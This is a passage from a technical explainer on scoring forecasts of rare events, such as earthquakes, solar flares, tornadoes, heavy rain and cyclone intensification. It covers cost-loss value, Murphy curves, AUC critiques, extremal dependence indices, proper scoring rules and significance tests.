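V = H − F × [(1 − s)/s] × [α/(1 − α)] when α is above s.

The first expression rises with α and the second falls, so V peaks at α = s. The PSS is therefore the largest relative value that a yes-or-no forecast has for any user.

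Users gain from the forecasts only if their α lies between c/(c + d), the share of "no" forecasts that an event follows, and a/(a + b), the share of alarms that prove right. These limits come from setting V to zero. For Finley's tornado forecasts they are 0.9% and 28%, and the distance between them, 0.271, is the Clayton score. The PSS thus gives the height of the value curve and the Clayton score gives its width, so the choice between the two scores depends partly on which users matter.

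For the two earthquake maps, the best alarm changes with the user's cost-loss ratio:

| C/L | Best alarm, baseline | Value | Best alarm, rival | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Top 200 | 0.20 | Top 200 or all | 0.00 |
| 1% | Top 200 | 0.51 | Top 50 | 0.45 |
| 2% | Top 50 or top 200 | 0.31 | Top 50 | 0.41 |
| 5% | Top 50 | 0.16 | Top 50 | 0.26 |
| 9% | None | 0.00 | Top 50 | 0.05 |

Switching from the rival's top 50 cells to the baseline's top 200 protects 150 more cells and catches two more earthquakes, so it is worthwhile only if 150C is less than 2L, which means a C/L ratio below 1.33%. The baseline has the higher AUC, but the rival is worth more to everyone with a ratio between 1.33% and 10%. These values are somewhat too high for both maps because the best alarms in the table were chosen using the test results.

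As with the PSS and the AUC, a positive value is not evidence that a candidate beats place-by-place averages. It beats them only where its value curve is above the baseline's, as the rival's is over part of the range.

ECMWF's *Decisions decisions* reports that the centre's ensemble had greater value than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. An ensemble gives a probability, so each user can act at a suitable threshold, whereas a single forecast gives every user the same yes or no.

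The model also explains why a biased forecast can be the better purchase. *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (Thornes and Stephenson, 2001) recommends reporting a value index alongside measures such as the PSS. In its example of a city deciding when to treat slippery roads, a provider who forecast the hazard 1.8 times as often as it occurred was worth more to the city than one who forecast it exactly as often as it occurred.

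Unlike in the model, protection rarely prevents the whole loss in practice, and people may stop responding after many false alarms. In that case, it can help to set the threshold above C/L so that people are more likely to heed the warnings they receive.

### Murphy curves

A value curve that picks the best alarm for each user, as in the table, ignores calibration. A Murphy curve instead shows what happens to users who take the stated probabilities at face value and act whenever the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio, θ. Dimitriadis and colleagues define the penalty for each case as

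- 2θ for a false alarm;
- 2(1 − θ) for a miss;
- 0 for a correct forecast.

A forecast exactly equal to θ gets a penalty of 2θ(1 − θ) whether or not the event occurs. The curve plots the average penalty against θ, so a lower curve is better. Its height is twice the user's avoidable loss per case, in units of L. At θ = ½, the height is the share of wrong forecasts.

The area under the whole curve is the Brier score. If an event follows a forecast of x, users with θ above x have a miss, and integrating 2(1 − θ) over θ from x to 1 gives (1 − x)². If no event follows, users with θ below x have a false alarm, and integrating 2θ from 0 to x gives x². The Brier score is the average of these squared errors.

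Every proper score, meaning one that rewards forecasters for stating their true probabilities, is likewise a weighted average of the Murphy curve's heights. The Brier score weights all values of θ equally, while the logarithmic score uses weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which are largest near 0 and 1. A forecast with the lower curve at every θ is therefore better on every proper score. If the curves cross, two proper scores can rank the forecasts differently because they weight the values of θ differently.

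In the ten-district example, the forecaster who said 90% and 80% has a Murphy curve with a height of 0.8 at θ = 0.5, because eight of the ten districts are false alarms. The colleague's curve has a height of 0.2 there, because the colleague misses two events. For θ between 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster makes no errors and has the lower curve. The first forecaster therefore dominates on the ROC graph, but the Murphy curves cross.

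The disagreement comes from poor calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that for two calibrated forecasts, the ROC curves cross exactly as many times as the Murphy curves. If one of two such forecasts dominates on either graph, it dominates on both.

### Four solar flare forecasts in three graphs

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend publishing three graphs together. A reliability curve plots how often events happened against the stated probability, so a calibrated forecast follows the diagonal. A ROC curve shows discrimination, and a Murphy curve shows the combined effect of calibration and discrimination. They draw the reliability curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm and replace each ROC curve with its concave hull, which is the ROC curve of the recalibrated probabilities.

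Their main example is the comparison of day-ahead solar flare forecasts mentioned earlier. It covers 577 days, and flares of at least the stated strength (class C1.0) occurred on 30.3% of them. The average score splits into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecast would lower its score. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on a constant forecast of 30.3%. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast, 0.211 on the Brier score, and is the same for every forecast.

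| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
| Belgian (SIDC) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| Korean (ASSA) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
| Irish (MCSTAT) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |

The American forecast has a lower Murphy curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so no user with a fixed cost-loss ratio has a reason to prefer the Korean forecast. The choice between the Korean and Irish forecasts depends on the user's threshold, because the Irish curve is lower up to about 0.30 and the Korean curve is lower above 0.50. The Korean forecast has the better Brier score, but the Irish forecast has the better logarithmic score because the Korean forecasters at least once gave zero probability to an outcome that then happened, which incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty.

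The split also shows that perfect recalibration would lower the Irish forecast's Brier score to about 0.16 and the Korean forecast's only to about 0.18. Someone with enough past data to correct the probabilities should therefore choose the Irish forecast. These figures are a little optimistic because the recalibration uses the test outcomes.

For stronger flares (class M1.0), which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days, the scores conflict more. The NICT forecast, which gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasts but an infinite logarithmic score. Most of the 17 did worse on the logarithmic score than a constant forecast of 3.5%, a rate known only in hindsight.

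### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand argues that the AUC depends on implicit assumptions about users and their costs, and that these assumptions differ for each forecast, although the AUC seems to require none.

His argument starts with a calibrated forecast and users who act whenever the probability exceeds their cost ratio c. Their avoidable loss per case is

loss(c) = c(1 − s)F(c) + (1 − c)s(1 − H(c)),

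where F(c) and H(c) are the false alarm rate and hit rate at threshold c. To summarise the forecast in one number, we average this loss over a population of users. Suppose their cost ratios have the same distribution as the forecast's own probabilities. Let f₁(c) be the density of the forecast probabilities before events, f₀(c) the density before non-events, and f(c) = s·f₁(c) + (1 − s)·f₀(c) the overall density. Because the forecast is calibrated, c·f(c) = s·f₁(c) and (1 − c)·f(c) = (1 − s)·f₀(c). The average loss is then

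s(1 − s) × [∫ F(c)f₁(c) dc + ∫ (1 − H(c))f₀(c) dc].

Each integral is the probability that a random non-event ranks above a random event, which is 1 − AUC. The average loss is therefore 2s(1 − s)(1 − AUC), so ranking forecasts by AUC is the same as ranking them by average loss. But each forecast's loss is averaged over a different population of users. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

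The two earthquake maps make the point concrete. If each group's probability is its observed frequency of earthquakes, the AUC gives these weights to users:

| Weight | Cost ratio, baseline | Cost ratio, rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 15% | 2% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 0.375% | 0.5% |

The average losses are 0.00445 for the baseline and 0.00520 for the rival, and the formula converts these back to the AUCs of 0.775 and 0.737. For both maps, most of the weight falls on users with tiny cost ratios, who would put most or all of the map under alarm. But the harm from missing an earthquake depends on the town, not on which map the town uses.

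Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) show that the problem remains even when costs are left out. The AUC is also equivalent to the share of correct forecasts averaged over a range of thresholds, and those thresholds again depend on each forecast's own probabilities.

### Replies and alternatives

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept screening as an important exception. If an agency can inspect only a fixed share of cases, it inspects the highest-ranked ones, whatever their probabilities. The AUC is then coherent, because all forecasts are compared over the same range of shares. Earthquake alarm maps that cover a fixed area are an example. If every share of the map is equally likely to be put under alarm, the average hit rate equals the area skill score with equal weights.

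Treating all alarm sizes as equally likely is still a strong assumption. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in two million. Nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population, yet the AUC gives that choice as much weight as any other. A partial area is a reasonable response because it leaves out the alarm sizes that no one would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) objects that partial areas have no clear meaning for decisions. That objection is fair when users act on each case separately, but for an agency with a limited budget, a partial area divided by F_max is the average hit rate over the alarm sizes the agency might afford.

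Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's assumption that users choose the best threshold. They call it too optimistic, because the best threshold in past data may not be the best in new data. Suppose instead that all cost ratios are equally likely and that each user takes the forecast value of a randomly chosen case as the threshold. With losses scaled so that either error counts as 1 when both are equally harmful, the expected loss is

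2s(1 − s)(1 − AUC) + (s² + (1 − s)²)/2.

The population of users is now the same for every forecast, so the AUC is coherent, but these users are strange because they ignore their own costs when setting the threshold. With a base rate of 1%, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.49 for a perfect ranking and 0.51 for the worst, because random thresholds raise so many false alarms that the ranking hardly matters. Flach and colleagues also give a version that weights events and non-events equally, with losses from 0.25 to 0.75. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reply that the AUC is coherent in this sense, but that its assumption about thresholds is unrealistic for most problems.

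In *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018), the dispute becomes a question of how people will use the forecast. Model A has an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33. Model B has a worse AUC, 0.67, and a better Brier score, 0.24. With all cost ratios equally likely, their expected losses are:

| How the user sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
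| At the user's own cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By flagging a larger share of cases when misses matter more | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks cases well, so it is the better choice for users who rely only on the ranking, but its poor probabilities make it the worse choice for anyone who takes them at face value.

Another practical objection to the AUC is that deliberately wrong probabilities can have a higher expected AUC than the true ones, as in an example by Byrne that Dimitriadis and colleagues cite. This cannot happen if forecasters know in advance how many events there will be, but they seldom do.

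Hand's alternative, the H measure, averages the loss over the same distribution of cost ratios for every forecast. He first suggested a symmetrical distribution centred on 0.5. For rare events, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces it with one that peaks at the base rate, where relative value equals the PSS. The peak is misleading, however, because the distribution is very wide. With a base rate of 1%, about 81% of the weight is on cost ratios above 10%, where neither earthquake map has any value. Hand and Anagnostopoulos regard the default as a convention and would prefer researchers to choose a distribution that suits the problem.

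Flores and colleagues offer a simpler way to do that. The user names the lowest and highest plausible cost ratios, l and u, and averages the Murphy curve between them. If x is the forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0), and clip() moves any value outside the range to the nearer limit, the average height is

[mean of (y − clip(x))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²]/(u − l).

They tested this on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they recommend a preventive drug, and the suggested thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a threshold of 2% in mind, had a much worse Brier score over all thresholds than the three others (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average loss within the disputed range was about 18% lower than theirs. It also came third of the four on AUC, so choosing by either Brier score or AUC would have ruled it out.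 The choice of the limits l and u, like the choice of F_max, can change which model comes out best, so the limits should also be fixed before anyone sees the results.

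## Checking what the scores hide when events are rare

Suppose a forecaster has a hit rate H of 0.8 and a false alarm rate F of 0.05. The PSS is 0.75, well above Finley's 0.523. If one case in a thousand is an event, a million cases contain 1,000 events and 999,000 non-events, so the forecaster has 800 hits and 49,950 false alarms. An event follows only 1.6% of the alarms.

An event is about sixteen times as likely after an alarm as on an average occasion. In the cost-loss model, acting on the alarms saves money on average for anyone whose protection costs between 0.02% and 1.6% of the loss. Evacuating a town costs a larger share, so an event would have to be much more likely after an alarm to justify it.

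### Precision and recall

Machine learning researchers call the share of alarms that prove right, a/(a + b), precision and the hit rate H recall. A precision-recall curve plots precision against H as the threshold falls. Random alarms have a precision equal to the base rate s at every threshold, so their line is horizontal at height s instead of diagonal as on a ROC plot.

For the two maps of 1,000 cells and ten earthquakes, the points are:

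| Cells under alarm | Baseline H | Baseline precision | Rival H | Rival precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 0.4 | 8% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Top 200 | 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.6 | 3% |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |

Straight lines between these points would overstate precision. Raising alarms in the baseline's top 50 cells and a random half of the next 150 gives an expected 5.5 hits from 125 alarms, a precision of 4.4%, but the straight line gives 5.75%.

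A common summary is average precision, which weights the precision at each threshold by the hit rate gained there. The baseline scores 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.046. The rival scores higher, at 0.057, although its AUC is lower (0.737 against 0.775). Average precision depends mostly on the highest-ranked cells, where the rival does better, while most of the AUC comes from thresholds that put a large part of the map under alarm.

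The main argument for precision-recall curves is that they leave out correct negatives, so easy non-events cannot inflate them. Adding 9,000 cells without earthquakes to the baseline map, ranked below all the others, raised its AUC from 0.775 to 0.978 but left its average precision at 0.046, because the alarm covers every earthquake before it reaches any of the new cells. Precision also measures the share of warnings that come true, which Doolittle found missing from Peirce's score.

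The main argument against them is that precision changes with the base rate even when the forecaster's ability does not. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an invented example with 1,000 forecasts in each of two periods. H is 0.55 and F is 0.05 in both, but events make up 10% of cases in the first period and 30% in the second. Precision rises from 55% to 82.5%, so someone comparing the two periods would think the forecasts had improved. Ferro and Stephenson argue that forecasters do not control how many events occur, so the number should not affect the assessment of their skill.

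The problem is worse when researchers remove some of the non-events to make the dataset more manageable. The forecaster with an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.05 would have a precision of 94% in a sample with equal numbers of events and non-events, but only 1.6% in actual use.

Neither objection matters much when a candidate and a baseline are scored on the same complete set of cases, because both have the same base rate. A forecast with the higher ROC curve everywhere also has the higher precision-recall curve everywhere, because precision falls as F rises for a given s and H. The two kinds of curve can rank the forecasts differently only when the forecasts' curves cross, and then the choice of forecast depends on which alarm sizes matter.

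When events are few, moving a single one can change average precision a lot. If one of the baseline's earthquakes had occurred in a top-50 cell instead of one of the next 150, its average precision would have risen by about a third, from 0.046 to 0.060, but its AUC would have risen by only 0.01. Reporting s and the precision at the alarm size people would use therefore seems better than relying on the area under the whole curve.

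Meteorologists more often use the critical success index (CSI), a/(a + b + c), which also leaves out correct negatives. Gilbert proposed it in his 1884 reply to Finley, whose forecasts have a CSI of 0.23. The CSI depends on the base rate in the same way. For that reason, *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026), which compares forecasts of increasingly rare weather, uses the PSS as its main yes-or-no score and reports the CSI in an appendix.

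### What happens to the PSS as events get rarer

The literature on the PSS includes the claim that the score is independent of the base rate. This seems to conflict with *The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008), which states that the PSS tends to zero for very rare events.

Both are right because they refer to different changes. Ferro and Stephenson call a measure base-rate independent if it can be written using only H and F. H describes the events and F describes the non-events, so collecting more of either leaves both rates roughly unchanged. They compare this with a medical test, which detects the same share of sick patients however many people catch the disease. This holds only if the additional events resemble the old ones. A forecaster assessed in winter instead of summer faces different weather, so H and F can change along with the base rate.

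Redefining the event more narrowly changes the task itself. Predicting more than 20 mm of rain is a different problem from predicting more than 5 mm, and usually a harder one. Let B be the number of alarms per event. Then

F = (B − H) × s/(1 − s).

If B stays within bounds as s shrinks, F goes to zero, even for a poor forecaster, and the PSS becomes almost equal to H. Stephenson and colleagues assume that H then falls as a power of the base rate,

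H ≈ κs^δ,

where κ and δ are constants for a given forecasting system. Random alarms have a δ of 1, and useful forecasts have a δ between 0 and 1. H would level off above zero only if δ were 0, which Stephenson and colleagues say nobody had documented for a weather forecasting system. With any larger δ, H and the PSS both tend to zero.

The odds ratio, ad/(bc), can also be written using only H and F, but under the same assumptions it goes to infinity for any useful forecast. An earlier study of rainfall forecasts had found that the PSS fell and the odds ratio rose for heavier rain, and had taken the rise in the odds ratio as evidence that heavy rain was easier to forecast. Stephenson and colleagues show that both trends are to be expected from the formulas.

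Baggio and Muzy reach the opposite limit, in which the PSS tends to 1 as the event becomes rarer. In their model, the weather variable is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed, and the event is a value above a high threshold. Their forecaster maximises the PSS by raising an alarm whenever the event's probability exceeds the base rate. The number of alarms per event then grows without bound, a case that Stephenson and colleagues rule out.

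The difference is large even in a single example. Suppose the predictable part and the noise have equal variance and the forecaster knows the true probabilities. The model then gives these results:

| Base rate | Alarm rule | H | F | PSS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Probability above 10% | 0.824 | 0.239 | 0.58 | 28% |
| 10% | As many alarms as events | 0.474 | 0.058 | 0.42 | 47% |
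| 0.1% | Probability above 0.1% | 0.935 | 0.099 | 0.84 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | As many alarms as events | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 17% |

As the event becomes rarer, the PSS rises under one rule and falls under the other, although the underlying probabilities are the same. The high score of 0.84 requires alarms on a tenth of all occasions for an event that happens on one occasion in a thousand. A PSS for a very rare event is therefore hard to interpret without the number of alarms per event.

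### The extremal dependence indices

If H shrinks towards zero for nearly every forecasting system, a more informative question is how fast it shrinks. Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score to measure this:

EDS = (ln s − ln H)/(ln s + ln H).

They tested it on 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. They first recalibrated the forecasts so that the number of alarms matched the number of events at every rainfall threshold. As the threshold rose, the PSS fell towards zero, but the EDS settled near 0.65. For persistence forecasts, which repeat the rainfall of the previous six hours, the EDS settled near 0.35.

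These values correspond to a δ of 0.21 for the Met Office and 0.48 for persistence. Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls by about 40% for the Met Office and by about two-thirds for persistence. It would fall by 90% for random alarms.

The EDS has a serious defect because its formula omits F. A forecaster who always predicts the event has an H of 1 and gets a perfect score. The EDS also depends on the base rate. In the two-period example, it drops from 0.59 to 0.34 although H and F stay the same.

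Ferro and Stephenson's solution is to replace s with F, which is almost equal to s for recalibrated forecasts of rare events. This gives the extremal dependence index,

EDI = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H).

They also define a symmetric version,

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)],

which stays the same if the event and the non-event swap names. Both range from −1 to 1, and random alarms score zero in large samples. In the two-period example, the EDI is 0.67 and the SEDI is 0.71 in both periods. As events become rarer, both indices approach (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) for recalibrated forecasts, the same limit as the EDS.

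In the model with equal signal and noise, a forecaster who issues as many alarms as there are events has an EDI of 0.58 at a base rate of 10% and 0.59 at 0.1%, while the PSS falls from 0.42 to 0.16. The EDI's theoretical limit in this model is 0.71, so even at a base rate of 0.1% the index can be 0.12 below its limit.

Ferro and Stephenson insist that forecasts be recalibrated before calculating these indices. Otherwise the limit depends on how the number of alarms per event changes as events become rarer. The forecaster at the start of this section has an EDI of 0.86 and a SEDI of 0.89, but issues 51 alarms per event, so these scores are a poor guide to how the forecasts would do for rarer events. Recalibration also makes precision equal to the hit rate H, so a high hit rate can no longer accompany low precision. However, recalibration is not always appropriate. For example, forecasters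 deliberately issue too many tornado warnings, and the public has to deal with the warnings as issued.

SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero, which happens easily with few events. EDI equals 1 whenever there are no misses, even if there are false alarms. Neither index measures κ, so a better index guarantees a higher hit rate only for sufficiently rare events, which may be rarer than the ones that matter. Zero on either index still means random alarms. A mean-based baseline can have a positive EDI, as persistence did at Eskdalemuir, so a candidate's index has to be compared with the baseline's.

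### Scores for stated probabilities

The PSS, the AUC and the extremal dependence indices do not measure calibration, so anyone who uses the forecast probabilities also needs a score that penalises miscalibrated ones.

Suppose the forecaster with an H of 0.8 and an F of 0.05 attaches probabilities to the yes-or-no forecasts. The calibrated probabilities are 1.6% for an alarm and 0.02% otherwise. Saying 5% instead of 1.6% would leave the alarms, the PSS and the AUC unchanged. But a user whose cost-loss ratio is 3% would then pay for protection on every alarm and lose money by doing so.

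The two standard scores for a stated probability p are the Brier score, or mean squared error, and the logarithmic score, which averages −ln p for events and −ln(1 − p) for non-events. Lower is better for both. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, give short proofs that both are proper. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

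q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so it too has its minimum at p = q. Forecasters can therefore do no better, on average, than to state the probability they believe.

A raw Brier score is hard to judge when events are rare, because it is close to zero for any sensible forecast. A constant forecast of 0.1% for an event with that base rate scores 0.000999. The Brier skill score (BSS) measures the improvement over such a constant, usually called climatology:

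BSS = 1 − Brier score/(s(1 − s)).

The calibrated forecaster in the example has a PSS of 0.75 but a BSS of only 0.012. For calibrated forecasts with just two values, the BSS equals the PSS multiplied by the Clayton score, which is 0.016 here because so few alarms are right. The forecaster who says 5% ranks the cases the same way but has a BSS of −0.05, which is worse than climatology.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities very differently. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls the event impossible has an expected BSS of −0.001, which is hardly distinguishable from climatology. By the Brier score, that forecast is better than any probability above 0.2%. By the logarithmic score, it receives an infinite penalty as soon as one event occurs. The drawback of such penalties is that a single unexpected event can decide a whole comparison. Serafini and colleagues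 suggest the logarithmic score where overconfidence could put lives at risk and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

### A betting score that favours wrong probabilities

Seismologists have also used a score based on gambling. In the parimutuel gambling score, each forecaster bets one unit on every cell of a map, putting p on an earthquake and 1 − p on none. Those who bet more than the average on what actually happens win money from the others. If the average probability is p̄, forecaster i's net winnings are

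- pᵢ/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake;
- (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there is none.

The method is appealing because it easily handles forecasts that leave some cells blank and seems to need no reference model. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes, used it in some of its experiments.

Serafini and colleagues prove that the score is improper in general. With a true probability of q, the expected winnings are

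(pᵢ − p̄)(q − p̄)/(p̄(1 − p̄)).

If the average bet is too high, everyone below the average can expect to win, and those furthest below it can expect to win the most. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0, 0.1% and 0.3%, so the average is 0.133%. The forecaster who said 0 can expect to win four times as much as the one who gave the correct probability.

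With only two forecasters, the expected winnings of the first are proportional to (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)², so the forecaster closer to the truth wins on average and the score is proper. The score becomes improper again if each candidate plays separately against the same reference model and the candidates are ranked by their winnings. For example, if the true probability is 0.1% and the reference forecasts 0.4%, a candidate that forecasts 0 can expect to win 0.0010 per cell, while one that forecasts the correct 0.1% can expect to win only 0.0009.

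When events are rare, the gambling score can easily lead to the wrong choice of forecast. Serafini and colleagues consider a map of 10,000 cells, each with a true event probability of 0.1%, and a reference forecast of 0.5%. They compare two candidate forecasts, one correct and the other too low by a factor of three, and state a preference only when a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Using the gambling score, they would choose the wrong candidate in about a third of tests and the correct one in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

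The error especially matters when comparing a forecast with a mean-based baseline, because the size of the bias depends on the baseline, which is often crude. Subtracting one forecast's Brier or logarithmic score from another's avoids the problem, because each score depends only on its own forecast and the outcome.

### Training on amounts instead of yes or no

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to build. If the event is wind above a high limit, a forecaster can train a model on whether each past case exceeded the limit. Or they can train it on the wind speeds themselves to predict a full probability distribution, then use that distribution to calculate the probability of exceeding the limit. Baggio and Muzy compare the two approaches.

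In the signal-plus-noise model, a yes-or-no record contains little information when nearly every entry is "no". A model trained on amounts learns from every case, because even a moderately windy day shows how the weather depends on the predictors. For N cases with event frequency s, the useful information is roughly proportional to Ns in the yes-or-no record and to N in the amounts. As events become rarer, the mean squared error of the probabilities from the model trained on amounts, divided by that from the model trained on the yes-or-no record, shrinks in proportion to s ln(1/s). This result assumes a large sample and the right family of distributions.

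Baggio and Muzy checked the theory with small neural networks, trained on 30 simulated sets of 65,536 cases each. At a base rate of 0.1%, each set contains about 65 events. As events became rarer, the PSS rose steadily for networks trained on amounts, but rose and then fell for those trained on yes-or-no outcomes. The BSS fell for both, but faster for the yes-or-no networks.

They then forecast wind and hourly rain one to six hours ahead at weather stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. Both approaches used the same inputs and nearly the same network. The AUCs were:

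| Event | Base rate | Hours ahead | Trained on yes or no | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 5% | 1 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Wind | 5% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Wind | 0.5% | 1 | 0.963 | 0.982 |
| Wind | 0.5% | 6 | 0.955 | 0.969 |
| Rain | about 4% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Rain | about 4% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
| Rain | about 0.4% | 1 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Rain | about 0.4% | 6 | 0.872 | 0.941 |

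The model trained on amounts did better in every row, and its advantage was larger for the rarer events. For wind, its PSS rose as the limit became more extreme, as in the theory. For rain, its PSS hardly changed, staying near 0.85 one hour ahead and around 0.75 six hours ahead, while the yes-or-no model's PSS fell sharply. Baggio and Muzy suspect that the predictors are better at telling wet hours from dry ones than at telling heavy rain from moderate rain.

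A model can have a high AUC and still give poor probabilities. Six hours ahead, the yes-or-no model for the rarer rain event ranked cases usefully, with an AUC of 0.872. But its logarithmic score was 0.031, worse than the score of about 0.026 that a constant forecast of 0.4% would have earned. Its BSS was also negative at the rarest rainfall limits, meaning its probabilities there were worse than climatology. The model trained on amounts did better, with a logarithmic score of 0.019 and a positive BSS.

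Local climate differences probably explain little of the high wind AUCs, because Baggio and Muzy set each station's wind threshold from its own records. For rain, they set the threshold from each station's wet hours only, so wetter stations still had more events. Their climatology is a constant rate, which is easy to beat. They also calculated the scores partly on data they had used to decide when to stop training. That could raise both models' scores somewhat, but they report that the ranking was the same on the separate test data.

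The result for rain did not depend much on the choice of distribution. Three families gave similar scores, with one slightly worse than the others. A family that fits badly could still remove the advantage, particularly for extremes far beyond the data.

### Rapidly intensifying cyclones

*TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) uses the PSS, CSI and BSS to evaluate how well physics-based and AI weather models forecast sudden strengthening in the tropical cyclones of 2023. It defines sudden strengthening as a rise in maximum wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which happens in roughly 5% of cases. The baseline is the average change in wind speed for each ocean basin and lead time, calculated from storms between 1980 and 2022.

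Most models had little or no ability to forecast these events. The clearest skill came from FNV3P2, a Google DeepMind model trained specifically on cyclones, and from a version of Pangu-Weather with a statistical correction for storm intensity. GEFS and GenCast had small positive BSS values at some lead times.

Those small values may not mean much. The average change in wind speed is presumably always far below 30 knots, so at longer lead times the baseline amounts to a constant "no". With a base rate of 5%, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.05, while a constant probability of 5% would score 0.0475. Someone who knew only the base rate could therefore get a BSS of 0.05 against this baseline.

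The models' scores are also not strictly comparable with each other, because Gomez and colleagues score each model only on the storms it tracked, and most models covered less than half of the cases. They also expect the corrected Pangu-Weather forecasts to have more false alarms in practice, because their test left out dates on which the storm was dissipating. More false alarms would lower both the PSS and the CSI, but the CSI would fall more. At a base rate of 5%, if H stayed at 0.5 and F doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the PSS would fall from 0.45 to 0.40 and the CSI from 0.26 to 0.17.

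## Testing whether a difference could be chance

Any comparison on the 1,000-cell map rests on ten earthquakes, just as Finley's hit rate rested on 51 tornadoes. Splitting the cells into smaller ones or scoring the map day by day would not change that. How well a comparison can rule out chance depends on the number of independent events, which is often smaller than the number of events in the table.

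Researchers usually judge whether a difference could be chance with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A two-sided p-value counts extreme results in favour of either forecast, so it suits a comparison in which either could turn out better.

### Events that only one forecast caught

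When two forecasts cover the same events, the simplest test is the exact McNemar test. It uses only the events that one forecast caught and the other missed, because events that both caught or both missed do not help to choose between them. If the two forecasts have the same true hit rate, each event used in the test is equally likely to have been caught by either forecast.

| Caught only by A | Caught only by B | Two-sided p |
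|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 |

The probability that all five events go to A by chance is 1/32, and the probability that all five go to B is also 1/32, so a 5-to-0 split has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the most uneven split possible, so five events can never give a p-value as low as 0.05. A 3-to-2 split is no evidence of a difference, because five coin tosses always come out at least that uneven.

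The last row could come from a test with 40 earthquakes in which both forecasts caught 20 and both missed 8. Forecast A's hit rate would then be 0.73 and forecast B's 0.58. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it isn't clear evidence that A is better.

On the 1,000-cell map, the rival's top 50 cells contained five earthquakes and the baseline's contained four. The p-value for this difference is 1, regardless of how many earthquakes the two sets of cells had in common.

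The test is fair only if both forecasts have the same area under alarm, since a forecaster can catch more events by raising more alarms. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, recommend adjusting the methods until their alarms cover the same volume of space and time, then comparing the share of earthquakes each catches. The other conditions for a fair baseline also apply.

### The binomial test for one set of alarms

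A different test shows whether a candidate's alarms caught more events than the baseline's rates would lead us to expect. Let τ be the share of space and time under alarm, weighted by the baseline as in the Molchan diagram. If the baseline is right and the candidate adds nothing to it, each event has a probability τ of falling under an alarm. The probability of at least h hits in N independent events is then

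p = Σ C(N, n) τⁿ (1 − τ)^(N−n), summed from n = h to n = N,

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n events out of N. Zechar and Jordan recommend this test for a single alarm set, and *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) writes it out in the same form.

In the earlier Molchan diagram example, a rival with 100 cells under alarm predicted four of the ten earthquakes. The weights change its p-value a lot, and the baseline's even more.

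| Alarm | Hits | τ by number of cells | p | τ by expected events | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's top 50 cells | 4 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Rival's 100 cells | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.1625 | 0.064 |

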